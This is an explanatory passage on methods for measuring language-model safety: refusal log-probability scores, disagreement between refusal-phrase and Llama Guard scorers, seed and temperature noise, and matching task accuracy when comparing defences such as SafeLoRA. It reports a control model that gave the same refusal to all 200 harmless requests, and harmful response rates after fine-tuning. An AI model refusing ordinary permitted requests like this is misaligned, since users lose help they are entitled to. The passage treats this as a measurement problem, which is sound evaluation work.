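Counting refusals uses only the answers that a model happened to give, although the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Offset Learning*, measure the probability of one fixed sentence, "I can't fulfill that request." They feed the sentence to the model token by token and add up the logarithms of the probabilities:

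refusal log-probability = Σ log p(next token of the refusal | request, earlier tokens)

They applied this to harmless requests that they had reworded to make refusal more likely. The starting model still did not visibly refuse 658 of them, but for 99.7% of these, the rewording made the refusal sentence more probable. Its average log-probability rose from −24.5 to −8.4, which corresponds to going from about 1 in 44 billion to 1 in 4,300. Sampling a few answers to each request would almost never reveal this change.

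Wang and colleagues chose the rewordings to raise this score, so the rise was expected. But it shows how much can change before the first refusal appears. Researchers could use the same measurement on harmful requests to see whether a method had moved a model further towards refusal than the control arm did.

Measuring the shift on each request takes far fewer requests than counting refusals, because each request gives a number instead of a yes or no. If the average shift is as large as the standard deviation of the shifts across requests, about ten requests are enough to detect it 80% of the time.

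Refusal log-probability measures how likely the model is to give one particular refusal sentence, so it can differ greatly from how often the model refuses. Wang and colleagues made four versions of the same 100 harmless requests, each with a higher refusal log-probability than the last, and the starting model refused 6%, 18%, 49% and 88% of them. The score ranked the four sets correctly by refusal rate. But in the last set, the sentence had a probability of only about 16%, so most of the refusals must have used other words. In the first set, its probability was about 1 in 4,000, although the model refused 6% of the requests.

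The choice of sentence can also decide the result. In the test with 658 requests, almost two-thirds of the rise came from the first token, "I", which can also begin a helpful answer. DAT, an adversarial training method that Akhondzadeh and colleagues tested, made Llama's standard refusals more likely and generic ones far less likely, so it could look like progress or damage depending on which sentence was used.

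A high score also doesn't mean that the model can tell which requests to refuse. As a control, Wang and colleagues trained a model to give the fixed sentence in reply to 1,000 harmless requests. Its attack success rate on AdvBench fell from 1% to 0%, and its refusal log-probability must have been close to perfect. But in a separate test it gave the same sentence in reply to all 200 harmless requests, so over-refusal needs to be measured alongside the score.

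### When scorers disagree

Researchers can also score the same answers with a second method. Lee and colleagues searched 91,090 answers for refusal phrases and rated them with Llama Guard, Meta's classifier for unsafe content. The two methods disagreed on 9,653 answers, or 10.6%. Of these, 92% contained no refusal phrase but were rated safe by Llama Guard. Counting every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful would therefore have included nearly 8,900 answers that Llama Guard rated safe.

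Scoring answers for harm changes the verdict on the layer-freezing defence, which had no effect on refusal rate against 100 harmful examples. On OLMo-2-13B, Llama Guard rated 89% to 95% of the undefended model's answers unsafe, compared with 23% to 63% of the defended model's. Across all six models, the defence raised the share of answers that were safe without a refusal phrase from 7% to 30%, and two-thirds of these answers included a legal or ethical warning. The harm score is closer than the refusal score to measuring what an attacker could get from the model, and it could still vary after the refusal score had reached its floor.

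Two judges can also rank models differently, especially when the rates are low. One judge that Latif and colleagues used gave Qwen2.5-1.5B and Claude Opus 4.8 nearly equal harmful response rates on SORRY-Bench, 5.7% and 5.5%. SORRY-Bench's own judge, which counts compliance, gave 13.1% and 23.2%, so a comparison of starting models using that judge would have made the small open model look much safer.

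An evaluation should count missing answers separately. VibeThinker-3B reached a final answer on only 765 of the 1,200 requests in AILuminate, a public safety test, and 140 of those answers were harmful. The rate of harmful answers is therefore 18.3% if measured per answer and 11.7% if measured per request. Training that made a model run out of space before answering more often could lower the per-request rate without making the model safer.

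### Noise between runs

Small differences are worth interpreting only if they would appear again in a second run. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* examined this with 150 checkpoints (saved versions) of Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B. Fraser, Dawkins and two colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions, repeated each run with five random seeds, and tested every checkpoint on SORRY-Bench's 440 requests. They ran the tests at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely next token, and at 0.7, where the choice is partly random.

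In the most extreme case, the same model, data and settings gave a harmful response rate of 73% with one seed and 82% with another, a difference of about 40 requests. If five runs span 9 points, their standard deviation is probably about 4 points. Chance alone could then make two methods differ by nearly 11 points with one run each, or by about 5 points with five runs each. The variation is probably smaller for models near the floor, but the differences researchers hope to find there are also smaller.

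The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped, so a study with only one seed might have found the opposite. Temperature had no clear effect on the Mistral models. If two papers used different temperatures, a difference between their results could therefore come from temperature rather than training, at least with some models.

Fraser and colleagues also tested the same models five times at temperature 0.7, and the scores of the fine-tuned models varied more than those of the starting models. Some of this extra variation is expected if fine-tuning moves a model away from the floor, because the random error in a rate is about 3.5 times larger at 40% than at 2%. Repeated tests of the starting model alone may therefore underestimate the noise after harmful fine-tuning.

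Setting the temperature to 0 doesn't always make results repeatable. Latif and colleagues tested the same models twice this way, with the same recorded settings. In one test, the GRPO model's harmful response rate was 3.0 points above the starting model's, and in the other it was 5.5 points below. For their main results, they instead sampled eight answers to each request. They redrew the 200 requests at random 5,000 times, keeping each request's answers together, to see how much the result depended on the choice of requests. This accounts for variation in requests and sampling, but not variation between training runs.

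### Comparing models that have learned the task

When researchers test whether a model stays safe through ordinary fine-tuning, a method that hardly trains the model will look very safe. Vishnubhotla and colleagues therefore propose choosing settings by how accurately the model does the task it is learning, and only then comparing safety. Accuracy may still differ between methods, but the difference will be visible.

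They tried this with SafeLoRA, a defence that corrects the weight changes from fine-tuning when they stray too far from the direction of the model's original safety training. The table shows their results for Llama-3.1-8B on two harmless tasks.

| Task | Version | Task accuracy | Harmful response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Starting model | 45.9% | 5.1% |
| Mathematics | Ordinary fine-tuning | 68.5% | 6.9% |
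| Mathematics | SafeLoRA, safest | 49.7% | 2.5% |
| Mathematics | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 67.8% | 3.2% |
| Science | Starting model | 48.1% | 5.1% |
| Science | Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.1% | 3.6% |
| Science | SafeLoRA, safest | 67.7% | 3.3% |
| Science | SafeLoRA, most accurate | 69.9% | 6.7% |

On mathematics, the safest SafeLoRA model learned little, gaining under 4 points of accuracy while ordinary fine-tuning gained more than 22. The most accurate SafeLoRA model is a fairer comparison because it learned almost as much as the ordinary model, and its harmful response rate was still less than half as high. On science, the most accurate SafeLoRA model was about 4 points less accurate than the ordinary one and also more harmful.

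These rates are all close to zero, but the test had 1,840 requests, so the mathematics result compares about 59 harmful answers with SafeLoRA to 128 without it. That gap is too large to be explained by the choice of requests, though repeating the training with other seeds might still change it.

High accuracy on the task doesn't guarantee that a model can still hold a conversation. After training on multiple-choice science questions, Qwen3-4B got 86.9% of them right, but its measured harmful response rate rose from 27.0% to 48.7%. Some of that rise may come from Llama Guard wrongly flagging single-letter replies as harmful. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend also measuring perplexity to catch incoherent answers. Perplexity is high when another language model assigns the text a low probability. They also suggest rewriting the harmful requests in the format that the model has learned, such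 as multiple choice, to test whether it picks a harmful option in the kind of task it was trained on. The starting model would need the same test, since it may refuse less in that format.
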